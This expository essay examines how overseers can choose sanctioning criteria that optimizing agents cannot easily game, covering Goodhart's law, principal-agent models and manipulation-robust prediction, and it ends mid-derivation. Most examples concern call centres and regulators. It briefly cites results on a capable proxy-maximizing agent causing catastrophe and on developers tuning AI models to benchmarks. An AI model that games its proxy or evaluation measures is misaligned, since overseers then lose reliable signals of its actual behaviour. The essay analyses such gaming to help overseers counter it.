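# Choosing sanctioning criteria that an optimizing agent cannot easily game

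## How sanctions come to depend on the agent's own metric

Regulators, auditors, company boards and safety evaluators all have some power to punish, whether by fining a bank, refusing to sign a set of accounts, dismissing a manager or withholding approval from a product. These oversight bodies can rarely see directly whether the people under them do their work well, so they base punishments on something they can measure, such as a capital ratio, a waiting time or a test result. A sanctioning criterion is the rule that sets the penalty based on that measurement, such as "Fine every bank whose capital falls below a set share of its assets."

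People and firms under oversight become good at improving the figures that decide their pay, profits or promotion. If the oversight body bases sanctions on a figure that improves along with those, they can escape punishment by carrying on as before, whether or not anybody benefits. Economists, public administration scholars and computer scientists have all written about this problem in their own vocabularies, and a small invented example is enough to define the terms.

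### A call centre that pays by the call

Suppose a company runs a telephone help line through several branches. Its goal is for customers' problems to go away, but it cannot observe this cheaply, so it pays staff one euro for every call they close. The agent here is a branch with its staff, and closed calls are the proxy, the measured quantity for which the agent earns its reward. Most proxies arise this way. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* lists test scores for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research. Each is related to what people care about but leaves part of it out.

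Staff can close a call by solving the caller's problem, which takes twelve minutes, or by cutting the caller off, which takes three. The count goes up by one either way. The queue never empties, partly because callers who were cut off ring again, and the second call counts too. In an eight-hour shift, one person can earn €40 by solving 40 problems or €160 by cutting off 160 callers. Cutting callers off is gaming, which is effort that improves a measurement without serving the goal.

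Head office hears complaints and appoints an overseer with the power to fine. He assumes that a branch which closes few calls must be idle, so he fines every branch whose staff average fewer than 60 closed calls a shift. The enforcement signal is the measurement on which a sanction actually depends, and here it is the proxy itself. He therefore fines a branch that solves every problem, because its staff close only 40 calls each, but not a branch that cuts every caller off. Conscientious staff who want to reach 60 have to cut off about 27 callers and solve 33 problems. The threat of a fine thus adds to the incentive that pay already gives staff to cut callers off, and it falls on exactly those who had resisted that incentive.

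His successor rings back a random sample of each branch's callers instead of using the count. She asks whether the problem has gone and fines the branch if fewer than 70% say yes. If callers answer truthfully and the sample is large, the two rules compare as follows.

| One person's shift | Calls closed | Problems solved | Share solved | Rule: at least 60 closed | Rule: at least 70% solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
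| Solves everything | 40 | 40 | 100% | fine | no fine |
| Cuts off 15 callers | 51 | 36 | 71% | fine | no fine |
| Cuts off 27 callers | 60 | 33 | 55% | no fine | fine |
| Spends half the shift cutting callers off | 100 | 20 | 20% | no fine | fine |
| Cuts everybody off | 160 | 0 | 0% | no fine | fine |

Staff can still game the call-back rule. They can cut off 15 callers a shift without risk, and to deter them from cutting off more, the fine must exceed the €109 difference between closing 51 calls and closing 160. A branch might also try to influence the call-backs, for example by pleading with callers for a kind answer. But hanging up on more people no longer protects staff from sanction. The example does not depend on the overseers' character, and both may be equally honest and hard-working.

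### Goodhart's law and the overseer's version of it

Before the company paid by the call, branches that closed many calls may well have been the better ones, since quick staff are often competent. The pay scheme destroyed that pattern. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a pattern found in past figures "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. The best-known version, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies Goodhart's law to the benchmarks developers use to compare AI models. As developers tune their models towards a test, the scores correlate less with the underlying capability and increasingly reflect the tuning.

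"Goodhart's law" covers several different mechanisms, however, and an overseer does not meet them all in the same way. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four. In their basic set-up a regulator cares about a goal G, which gives every state s of the system a value, but can observe only a metric M, and so it permits the states in which M(s) ≥ c for some threshold c. (The rule about 60 closed calls has this form.)

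In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so whoever selects on the metric also selects for the noise. The branch at the top of this month's table is probably good, but it probably also had easy callers. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can register and the readings come out too low. In the causal variant, the regulator's own intervention changes the relation behind the metric. For example, someone who trusts a wind model and builds many windmills in one place will slow the wind there. In the adversarial variant, an agent with different goals breaks the relation between metric and goal. The usual example is a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the authorities offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred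 cobras to collect it.

An oversight body that can punish faces the adversarial variant, because the thing it measures belongs to somebody who knows about the measurement and has plans. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways in which this goes wrong. One of them needs an incentive, and a sanction is an incentive. They write the agent's goal after the regulator has stepped in as

G_A(new) = G_A(old) + M_R,

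where M_R is the regulator's metric: the agent still wants what it wanted before, and now it also wants a good reading. It then looks for some cause of the reading that the regulator had not observed or had taken to be constant, and changes it. In the call centre that cause is who ends the call. Nobody hung up on customers before there was money in it, so nobody thought to record it.

Trouble can also arise when the regulator offers the agent no incentive. The regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, its goal plus some irrelevant component X, and the agent, which knows this, selects on its own metric, M_A = G_A · X. Suppose head office keeps the staff who close the most calls, a number that depends on their skill (G_R) and on how easy their calls are (X). A branch manager wants his friends to keep their jobs (G_A), so he seats them at the desks that take easy calls, such as password resets. Head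 office selects on closed calls and the friends stay, although nobody has falsified the count. The seating plan helps them only because head office selects on that count. Manheim and Garrabrant place this case closest to Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, which holds that social indicators attract more corruption the more heavily people rely on them for decisions.

The other mechanisms still operate when the agent is an adversary. Agents can exploit extremal and causal effects on purpose, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional variant as unavoidable for any inexact metric. It affects even the better of the two overseers. If she rings back only twenty callers per branch, a branch that solves 80% of its calls will fall below her 70% line about 9% of the time by chance. A criterion that resists gaming can therefore still penalize an innocent agent because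 of noise, meaning variation in the measure that the agent does not control.

### When optimizing the proxy does harm

Gaming can break the correlation between a metric and a goal without damaging the goal. An idle call centre might serve its customers better after the company starts to pay by the call, even with the gaming that follows. Neth describes more exactly when the goal is damaged, using a model that the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In his illustration, the true value of a state is the sum of two quantities, x and y. Resources are limited, so that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. The best attainable state has x = y ≈ 3.32, with a value of about 6.6. An optimizer that maximizes a proxy measuring only x moves every resource out of y and stops at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where the true value is about 4.25.

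Whether that counts as harm depends on where the system began. It is a serious loss if the system started at x = y = 3, with a value of 6, but a small gain if it started at x = y = 2, with a value of 4. Neth points out that the optimizer stops lowering y only because y has a lower bound. He uses this point against Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose theorem guarantees a loss only where the lower bound of some neglected feature is low enough.

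The same arithmetic applies to oversight, because a sanction can impose a lower bound that would not otherwise exist. Suppose an overseer punishes any state in which y falls below 3, heavily enough that the optimizer complies. The optimizer still maximizes only x, but it now stops at x ≈ 3.58 and y = 3, where the true value is about 6.58, very close to the best attainable. If the overseer instead demands a minimum of x, as an overseer who counts closed calls does, nothing improves, because an optimizer at x = 4.25 already satisfies every achievable minimum.

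### Kir's thesis

In an April 2026 preprint on Zenodo, Roman Kir turns this contrast into a general claim about oversight. He argues that external oversight fails when the agent can reach the "enforcement variable" by optimizing its own proxy. This can happen without biased reviewers or a weak institution. Kir calls the condition proxy-captured authority and divides it into two kinds.

In observation collapse, the authority measures the same thing that the agent optimizes. The overseer who counts closed calls is a pure case because he has no other information, so the branch that cuts everybody off looks to him like the best in the company. Sending a second person does not help if that person reads the same log. In a companion note on what he calls role collapse, Kir argues that a separate checker working within the same representation as the system it checks finds only faults that the system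 had already exposed, whether the checker is another team or an outside institution. An external auditor who recounts the call centre's closed calls will confirm the total of 160.

Enforcement collapse, in which the authority has independent evidence but still punishes through the agent's metric, is harder to notice. For example, the second overseer might ring customers back every month and record what they tell her, while the contract between head office and the branches allows a fine only for a low count of closed calls. She would know which branches hang up on people, but they would face no penalty for it, and a visitor who saw her files would think the oversight excellent. A sensible organisation can end up in this position because the count arrives daily, costs nothing and leaves no room for dispute, whereas a branch can dispute a survey of fifty callers.

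Kir asks for an enforcement signal that is orthogonal to the proxy, meaning roughly that it does not change when the agent does more of what raises the proxy. The call-back share is better still, since it falls when staff cut more callers off. Kir asks for the orthogonal signal at the point of enforcement, so having such evidence elsewhere in the organization does not count.

As a general claim, this needs two amendments. First, biased reviewers can also ruin oversight, although Kir contrasts his condition with bias as though only his condition could. The defensible claim is that oversight can fail without bias. Second, the word "reach" covers harmless cases. An agent that can reach the enforcement signal by optimizing its proxy does no damage if the only way to raise the proxy is to serve the goal. Suppose the telephone system logged a call as closed only after the customer had confirmed,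 on a line that staff could not touch, that the problem was gone. The same number could then serve as both proxy and enforcement signal, and fining branches for a low count would be reasonable. This kind of failure also requires distortion, a mismatch between what the measure rewards and what the goal requires.

In a single-author preprint, Kir compares four authorities in clinical and financial regulation, two that failed and two that functioned, and concludes that orthogonality at the point of enforcement decided the outcome in each pair. Two pairs are too few to separate the effect of the choice of signal from other differences between the authorities, such as budgets, legal powers or the sort of firm they supervise. The comparison may also be circular, because anyone who already knows that an authority worked will find it easy to judge its signal independent. Kir's background adds little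 support for the thesis, since in StratoAtlas' *Origin*, a page on his own site, he describes himself as a product and system designer who has worked on complex business products, not as a regulatory researcher. These weaknesses don't affect the mechanism, which follows from the call-centre arithmetic without any cases, but they mean that the preprint gives little idea of how often real oversight fails in this way rather than another.

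### Why the usual remedies miss it

Older explanations for ineffective oversight include corruption, regulatory capture and incompetence. A corrupt official takes bribes. A captured agency comes to serve the industry it regulates at the public's expense, perhaps because its staff hope for jobs there or hear only from that industry. Incompetent overseers lack the skill or money to understand what they see.

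All of these are faults in the overseer, and their remedies act on the overseer. Prosecutors deal with bribes, limits on moving between agency and industry or consumer representation work against capture, and training and larger budgets work against incompetence. With all these remedies in place, an overseer who counts closed calls would still fine the branch that solves every problem. He may well do more harm, because he would miss fewer conscientious branches. Only a different enforcement signal helps, and how to get one depends on the kind of collapse. Under observation collapse somebody has to start phoning customers, while under enforcement collapse somebody already does and the contract has to be changed.

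Conversely, an inspector can have a good signal and still be corrupt. If he calls customers back but takes a bribe to discard their answers, redesigning the criterion won't fix the problem.

In a later note, Kir describes a related failure, which he calls incentive reflection, with three cases from healthcare AI and automated hiring. The overseer's own rewards rise with the outcomes that the overseer should be judging, so the oversight is fully active but pushes towards the wrong outcomes. If head office paid the second overseer a bonus on the company's total of closed calls, she would have reason to go easy on the branches that hang up, even if her call-backs were good. The remedy is to change how she is paid.

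In practice, the failures occur together. An industry that has captured its regulator will press for a criterion its members can easily satisfy, and it can usually offer one because it already produces the figures. If a later government replaces the agency's staff with honest people, they inherit the rulebook, and its criterion still favors the industry.

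## What makes a criterion hard for the agent to move

A criterion is easy to move when the agent can improve its measured value with little effort and without doing any good. Economists who study pay have worked out the math for bonuses. The same math applies to sanctions, because a fine that shrinks as the measured value improves directs effort in the same way as a bonus that grows.

### Several tasks and one measurement

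Older theories of pay assumed the agent had a single task, so the only difficulty was getting him to work hard without exposing him to too much risk. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) lets him divide his effort among several tasks, choosing efforts t = (t1, …, tn) at a personal cost C(t). His employer, the principal, receives a benefit B(t) that she may be unable to observe. She observes signals that depend on his efforts and on noise, and she pays a wage that rises with each signal at a rate she chooses. A higher rate on one signal makes the agent work harder at whatever raises it, but may also draw him away from tasks that no signal records.

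Their leading example is the dispute over paying teachers by test results. Suppose scores reflect the teaching of basic skills (t1), while nothing records the teaching of higher-order thinking (t2), although teachers do some of that unpaid. If the scores contain no noise, the best rate to pay for them is

α1 = B1 − B2 · (C12 / C22).

B1 and B2 are the values of a little more effort on each task. The subscripts on C mark second derivatives of the cost, and their ratio is how much effort a teacher takes from thinking skills for each extra unit she puts into basic skills. If an extra hour of drill displaces an hour of something more valuable, the calculated rate is negative. But a school that fined teachers for good scores would get bad scores, since anyone can lower a class's results without effort. The school should therefore pay nothing for scores, even if they are perfectly accurate. If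 drill makes teaching thinking skills easier, C12 is negative and the school should pay more for scores than B1 alone would justify.

Home remodelling contracts, a second example, rarely penalize late completion, although delays are common and miserable for the owner. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a builder will do a certain amount of work without any special incentive and doesn't mind how he divides it between working fast and working carefully. Nobody can measure the care he takes, but the job is worthless without it. Any reward for speed, however small, then leads him to put all his effort into speed. They prove that the best linear contract therefore pays a fixed sum, even to a builder who doesn't mind risk. Commercial construction contracts do often include lateness clauses, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to buyers who can specify and check quality.

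An overseer should therefore compare each criterion with having no sanction. She should also consider weakening the reward that causes the trouble, since Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a principal can encourage an unmeasured task by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. In the call centre, head office could stop paying per call.

### Distortion and risk

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) reduces the quality of a performance measure to two numbers, distortion and risk. Distortion is the measure's mismatch with the goal, and risk arises because noise makes the agent's income depend on luck.

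A simplified version of the model makes both exact. The agent chooses efforts a = (a1, a2) at a cost of half the sum of their squares, so each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The goal is V = v·a, where v lists the value of a unit of each effort and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add". The measure is P = p·a + ε, where p lists how much a unit of each effort raises P and ε is noise with variance σ². The principal pays b for each unit of P. An extra unit of the first effort earns the agent b·p1 and costs him a1, so he stops where the two are equal. The same holds for the second effort, so he chooses a = bp.

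The total surplus, meaning the value produced less the cost of effort and the cost of risk, is then

b(v·p) − ½b²(p·p) − ½rb²σ²,

where r is the agent's aversion to risk and the last term is what he would pay to be rid of the uncertainty. The weight that makes this largest is

b = (v·p) / (p·p + rσ²).

Noise lowers the weight only if the agent is risk-averse, but distortion lowers the surplus even when he is risk-neutral (r = 0). Pay can only scale the agent's efforts along the direction p. The best point on that line is the projection of v, which lies |v|·cos β from the origin, where β is the angle between v and p. The surplus there is ½|v|²cos²β. A principal who could dictate every effort would choose a = v and get ½|v|². The share of the maximum surplus that remains is therefore cos²β, which is three quarters at 30 degrees, half at 45 and a quarter at 60.

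Baker's index is the cosine of the angle between p and v. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, squares it to get a share of surplus and shows that noise multiplies this share by a separate factor, 1/(1 + rσ²/(p·p)). Suppose call-centre staff can solve problems or record faults for the engineers, and both are equally valuable, so v = (1, 1). A measure that counts only solved problems has p = (1, 0), which is at 45 degrees to v. With r = σ² = 1, distortion halves the attainable surplus and risk halves it again, leaving a quarter.

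The angle between the measure and the goal can mislead when effort on one task makes another easier. In Budde's example, the goal counts only the first task, the measure counts both equally, and the agent's cost is a1² − a1a2 + a2², so effort on either task lowers the cost of the other. Three quarters of the surplus survives, rather than the half implied by the 45-degree angle, because even a perfectly aligned measure would lead the agent to do some of both tasks. If the agent is risk-averse enough, the principal does better with this distorted measure than with an aligned one with the same signal-to-noise ratio. An overseer therefore has to know what the agent finds easy as well as what the measure leaves out.

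### Seven versions of the call centre

Let a1 now be effort spent on solving problems and a2 effort spent on cutting callers off. Suppose a unit of a2 closes twice as many calls as a unit of a1, so the proxy is p = (1, 2), and does as much harm as a unit of a1 does good, so the goal is v = (1, −1). Head office pays 1 per closed call. Without sanctions, staff choose (1, 2), which is worth 1 − 2 = −1 measured by the goal.

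The angle between this proxy and the goal is about 108 degrees, so its cosine is negative. An overseer should check that sign first, because squaring the cosine hides it. Here the squared cosine is 0.1, which corresponds to a tenth of the surplus, but the formula for the best weight gives b = −0.2. Head office could gain that tenth only by charging staff for closed calls, and staff would have to respond with negative effort. Since effort can't go below zero, the best rate is zero.

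With a sanction added, a criterion is a rule that reduces the branch's fines by 2 for every unit by which some reading improves. Criteria differ only in which efforts improve the reading. We represent this choice as a direction c of length one, so that no criterion does better merely because its units are larger. Staff respond with a = p + 2c, unless that would make an effort negative.

| What improves the reading | Direction | Change in reading if the branch doubles everything | Efforts chosen | Value |
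|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sanction | – | – | (1, 2) | −1 |
| Closed calls (the proxy) | (1, 2)/√5 | +2.24 | (1.89, 3.79) | −1.89 |
| Solved problems only | (1, 0) | +1 | (3, 2) | +1 |
| Orthogonal to the proxy | (2, −1)/√5 | 0 | (2.79, 1.11) | +1.68 |
| Orthogonal, opposite way | (−2, 1)/√5 | 0 | (0, 2.89) | −2.89 |
| Fewer cut-offs | (0, −1) | −2 | (1, 0) | +1 |
| The goal itself | (1, −1)/√2 | −0.71 | (2.41, 0.59) | +1.83 |

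A sanction on the proxy nearly doubles the damage. Both orthogonal criteria satisfy the condition Kir treats as decisive, yet one is the second-best in the table and the other is the worst. Both are realistic. At efforts of (1, 2), the share of callers whose problem staff have solved points exactly along (2, −1). It stays the same if the branch does twice as much of everything, and it rises with a little more solving or a little less cutting off. A limit on average call length points the opposite way, and the branch can meet it by hanging up sooner, though not by doing more of everything.

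As long as neither effort reaches zero, the value in the last column is −1 + 2√2·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the criterion and the goal. The sanction does more good than the proxy does harm only if θ is below about 69 degrees. The angle between the criterion and the proxy does not appear in the formula.

Orthogonality stops the branch from satisfying the overseer by doing more of the same. Suppose she fines any branch whose reading is below 1. Staff who work as they always have, at (1, 2), score 2.24 on closed calls and 1 on solved problems, so neither rule would make them change. If she raises the threshold for solved problems to 2, a branch that finds it hard to change its habits can meet it by doing twice as much of everything, which also doubles the damage. Along (2, −1), the same staff score 0 however busy they are, so they have to change the mix. Whether the new mix is better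 depends on the criterion's alignment with the goal.

The last column leaves out the staff's own effort. Once head office counts that effort against the result, the criterion along the goal scores −1.26, because staff are still paid for every closed call and now work too hard. The penalty on cut-offs scores +0.5, the best attainable result, because it exactly cancels the harmful part of the pay scheme and leaves the rest unchanged. So an overseer who knows how the agent earns its reward should align the sum of reward and sanction with the goal, though the sanction by itself may look lopsided.

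### Orthogonal does not mean statistically independent

An enforcement signal has to respond to effort, and in the right direction. If the overseer fined branches whenever a coin came up tails, nobody could game her criterion, because the coin toss is independent of the number of closed calls. But staff would go on choosing (1, 2), since nothing they do affects the coin. The fines would fall on good and bad branches alike, and risk-averse staff would want higher pay to accept them.

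Orthogonality describes how a reading responds when an agent changes its behaviour, while correlation describes how two readings vary together across agents. Orthogonal signals are also uncorrelated if solving and cutting off vary across branches independently and by the same amount. But real branches may differ mainly in how energetic they are, with the busy ones doing more of both. The signal along (2, −1) will then be higher where more calls are closed, and an analyst who looked for independence in the records would reject a good criterion.

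The opposite mistake, assuming that staff can't influence a measure because past records show no correlation, is more dangerous. Closed calls and customers' survey answers may appear unrelated because no branch has yet had a reason to plead for kind answers. The lack of correlation is weak evidence of what staff will do once fines depend on the survey, so an overseer has to test how the survey results respond.

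### Does every criterion become a target in its turn?

Once fines depend on call-backs, branches have as much reason to game the call-back share as they had to game closed calls. Goodhart's law seems to imply that the share will also become unreliable, and that the overseer will keep needing new signals. If so, choosing criteria carefully only delays the problem.

In every row of the vector example's table, staff know the criterion and respond to it as profitably as they can. The good criteria still work because the most profitable response to them serves the goal. A criterion is protected when gaming it is less profitable than serving the goal, even if the agent knows the rule.

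Even a bad measure can work if gaming it takes enough effort. Suppose the telephone system makes staff enter a supervisor's code before it drops a caller, so that the total cost of effort becomes ½(a1² + k·a2²), where k is how much harder it has become to cut callers off. The company still pays staff 1 per closed call, everybody still knows it, and there are no fines. Staff then choose (1, 2/k), and the value is 1 − 2/k, which is −1 at k = 1, zero at k = 2 and 0.8 at k = 10.

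Several measures together can also end the regress. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, studies the scorecard, a management tool that sets financial and non-financial measures side by side. He defines a set of measures as balanced if no change in behaviour can move one measure while leaving the goal and all the other measures unchanged. He proves that a balanced set, suitably weighted, leads a risk-neutral agent to do exactly what the principal wants. In the call centre, closed calls point along (1, 2) and cut-offs along (0, 1), and neither is a good guide to the goal, which is (1, −1). But closed calls minus three times the cut-offs gives (1, 2) − (0, 3) = (1, −1), so staff can optimize that score without departing from the goal.

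First, the answer fails when part of the goal leaves no evidence that would stand up in a court or tribunal. Budde shows that when a set of measures is balanced and none is superfluous, no explicit contract can achieve the best outcome if even one measure has to be dropped because outsiders cannot verify it. Customer surveys are among his examples of measures that may be unverifiable. If branches can successfully dispute the count of cut-offs, the overseer is left with only closed calls, and the objection holds in her case.

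A criterion can also become easier to game. A firm would not pay a consultant €50,000 to find a loophole for one branch, but across 500 branches the fee comes to €100 each. Practice and skill also make gaming easier. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves an extreme case, in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will bring about catastrophe unless the instructions specifying the proxy are astronomically long. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a short specification can improve on the present state of affairs, a result the paper calls Goldilocks' law. The theorem can't be used to estimate where any actual agent falls between these two cases. It does mean that a criterion that was safe with one agent may not be safe with a more capable one, so a measurement of how hard it is to game is valid only for a limited time.

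Higher stakes can also make a criterion worth gaming. If a trick costs a fixed sum, an agent will ignore it while the expected fine is small, but use it once the overseer raises the fine or measures more often. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, find a similar problem in executive pay. In their model, a manager divides resources between two objectives and knows privately when a shift will improve the measurement without improving the result. Stronger incentives on the badly measured objective would only encourage more such shifts. They recommend weak incentives on that objective and a manager who personally cares about it more than the firm does. A company board can follow this advice, but a regulator can seldom choose who runs the firms it oversees.

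Gaming that takes too many resources to be common may still be wasteful. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that manipulation that uses up resources could replace the noise term in their model, in which case the principal should weaken incentives until the waste balances the extra real work. A criterion that branches can satisfy only by hiring people to prepare for the survey may do some good, but part of the effort it prompts goes into the preparation.

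### When more optimization is useless and when it does harm

A criterion that agents can partly game may still be worth having if the gaming only makes further effort pointless. Mathematical work from 2024 and 2025 distinguishes this from cases where further optimization damages the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. They select the candidates with the highest M, which could be research papers, plans or computer programs, and study how G changes as selection becomes stricter. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, M stops being informative about G among the top candidates, so stricter selection is useless. In the strong form, M and G become negatively correlated among the top candidates, so stricter selection is harmful.

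Which form applies depends on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. If G and ξ are independent and both normally distributed, the correlation fades so slowly that selection stays useful for almost any practical purpose. If G has an upper limit and ξ follows an exponential distribution, the average G rises and then levels off. If ξ instead follows a power law, huge discrepancies are still rare but far more common than under a normal distribution, and the average G rises at first and then falls sharply. The top candidates are selected for their extreme discrepancies, and their G is eventually no better than a random candidate's. "Harm" in this case means losing what moderate selection had gained.

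For such thick-tailed discrepancies, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest never selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal before any selection. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest safe selection is the top 49%, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures come from approximations for small discrepancies, so they are better read as a warning about rough magnitudes than as a design rule.

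The assumption that G and ξ are independent fits gaming poorly. In the call centre, the discrepancy between proxy and goal is (1, 2)·a − (1, −1)·a = 3a2, where a2 is the effort spent cutting callers off, and that effort also lowers the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that under some kinds of dependence, the average G can fall without limit as selection tightens. They also simulate a recommendation program whose designers underestimate how much its suggestions shape the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, but the version that scores highest on the measure scores 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

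Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and classify outcomes by what happens to the goal. They add a benign form, in which the measure becomes less informative but the goal keeps rising. This happens when goal and discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, even if the two are correlated. They define the strong form more severely, as the goal being driven to its minimum, and construct a case in which large discrepancies tend to accompany small values of the goal. The average goal then shrinks towards zero as selection tightens, which is worse than picking at random. Thinner tails make it shrink faster, the opposite of what the independent case suggests. So if the efforts that inflate the reading also damage the goal, an overseer cannot infer safety from the absence of extreme readings.

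Nobody has measured these distributions for real sanctioning criteria, and an overseer will rarely know the distribution of a discrepancy she cannot observe. The results still support using moderate thresholds rather than contests. A branch that has reached a threshold of 70% solved gains nothing by working on the survey any further, whereas a rule that fines every branch except the one with the highest share rewards whoever finds the largest discrepancy.

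## Testing a criterion for gaming before and after adoption

An overseer can't observe the gap between a reading and her goal, but she can find out how far the reading moves when money depends on it. Before adopting a criterion, she can test this by attaching small sums to it in a trial. After adopting it, she can check whether the reading still correlates with the results she wanted. The later check is harder because it requires some independent evidence about the goal, and because innocent causes can weaken the correlation just as gaming does.

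### Estimating what it costs to fake a reading

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, study a decision-maker, such as a lender, who scores people on several behaviours. Each person has a natural level x of each behaviour, which is what he does when nothing depends on it. The rule gives him β for every unit of a behaviour, and moving d units away from his natural level costs him ½cd². The next unit costs c·d and earns β, so he stops at d = β/c. With several behaviours, β becomes a list of weights and C a matrix of costs, and the behaviour that the decision-maker observes is

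x* = x + C⁻¹β.

In words, each person's behaviour is what it would have been anyway, plus a shift that grows with the reward for a behaviour and shrinks with the difficulty of changing it. The off-diagonal entries of C show whether faking one behaviour makes another easier or harder to fake.

Suppose the overseer of the call centre takes €2 off a branch's fine for every thank-you message from a customer, and €2 for every problem that stays solved for a week. Begging for messages is easy (difficulty c = 1), while faking a lasting solution is hard (c = 10). A branch will add 2/1 = 2 messages and 2/10 = 0.2 faked solutions, which lowers its fine by €4.40 without changing its service. If every branch did the same, she could cancel the effect by adding €4.40 to every fine. But a branch that finds both tricks twice as easy adds 4 messages and 0.4 faked solutions and saves €8.80, so its fine is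 €4.40 lower than that of an equally good branch. If she changes the weights to €1 for messages and €3 for lasting solutions, that gap falls to €1.90.

The damage therefore comes from differences in agents' ability to game the criterion. To predict this damage, an overseer has to know how much each reading moves and how much that movement varies between agents.

To estimate the costs, the experimenter first records behaviour while nothing depends on it and then assigns weights at random. If an extra €1 per message produces one extra message on average, c is 1. The weights are assigned at random because branches also change for other reasons, and an overseer who chose the weights herself might put high ones where change was already under way. Once she knows the costs, she can choose the weights that will predict best after everybody has responded to them. Björkegren and colleagues call such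 a rule strategy-robust. Compared with an ordinary regression, it gives up some accuracy on past data to gain accuracy in use.

One of their simulations has three behaviours, and the most informative is also the easiest to fake. A random half of the population fakes ten times as easily as the rest. An ordinary regression has an average squared error of 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people respond to it. The robust rule's error in use is about 7. The usual remedy in industry is to re-estimate the rule on the new data, but here that makes the weights swing back and forth. The second rule omits the faked behaviour, people stop faking it, and the third rule includes it again. After a thousand rounds the error still alternates between roughly 1,100 and 8,400. The parameters are deliberately unfavourable, and in other cases retraining does stabilise.

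### A phone app in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues then tried the method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya commonly use applicants' phone habits to decide on small loans, and some borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limit. Regulations kept the researchers from lending money, so they built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them accordingly.

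In the first weeks, payment did not depend on behaviour. The researchers then randomly assigned participants rules that each paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call that week, up to 250 shillings. They used the responses to estimate a cost for each behaviour. The last column below is the reciprocal of that cost, roughly the weekly change that one extra cent per action would produce.

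| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Change per extra cent |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the owner | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of a call, in seconds | 3.1 million | almost none |

Texts were easy to fake and calls were harder, and outgoing communication was easier to change than incoming. Complex statistics, such as how much a person's talk time varied, were harder to change than simple counts. The individual estimates are imprecise, however. Even the largest response, in texts sent, was only about one and a half times its standard error when measured directly. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found faking twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

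In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use resembled that of a certain type of person, such as a high earner. The standard rule for income rewarded outgoing calls and texts received, and penalized texts sent. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the penalty on texts sent by almost three-quarters, dropped texts received, and added a penalty on evening texts. The researchers randomly varied which rule people faced and whether the app showed them its weights.

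When people knew only the target, the standard rules typically missed the correct payment by $3.78. Disclosing the weights raised this error by 23%, to $4.64. With robust rules, the error under disclosure was $4.13, or 9.3% above $3.78. The sizes of these two increases are uncertain, with standard errors of about 6 and 4 percentage points. Across all targets, the error under disclosure was 11% lower with the robust rules than with the standard rules, a difference that chance would not readily explain. For income alone, the advantage was 5% and could easily be due to chance.

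The experiment supports the method more than any particular number. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income to begin with, so there was little accuracy to lose. The model ranked the rules correctly but predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, far above the actual error. Participants responded less when the app charged them for an action than when it paid them, so an overseer who plans to use fines should include penalties in her trial. The stakes were about the size of a typical small digital loan, so the estimates can't show what people would do to save a business.

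An overseer who cannot run a trial can ask people who know the work. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 respondents, including researchers and local staff, to guess how Kenyans would respond to such payments. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the experimental costs. In simulations, rules built on the guesses still improved predictions substantially for one of the two main targets and did not make them appreciably worse for the other.

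Leaving out every reading that agents can fake is even easier, but it throws away information. In the same researchers' simulations, the robust rule did better than this because it still used some of the information in the manipulable behaviours.

### Giving a manipulable reading less weight than the data suggest

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, prove that a decision-maker should commit to putting less weight on a manipulable measure than the data would seem to justify. In their model, an agent has a natural action η, which the decision-maker wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. The decision-maker observes x = η + mβγ, where β is the weight she puts on x and m measures how easy the action is to manipulate. A higher weight makes x depend more on γ, so she learns less about η from it.

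In their numerical example m = 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. The decision-maker's estimate of η is βx, after a correction for the average amount of gaming. Her error is then β²γ − (1 − β)η, and its average square is

(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the loss from giving the reading too little attention, and the second is the loss from gaming, which attention to the reading provokes.

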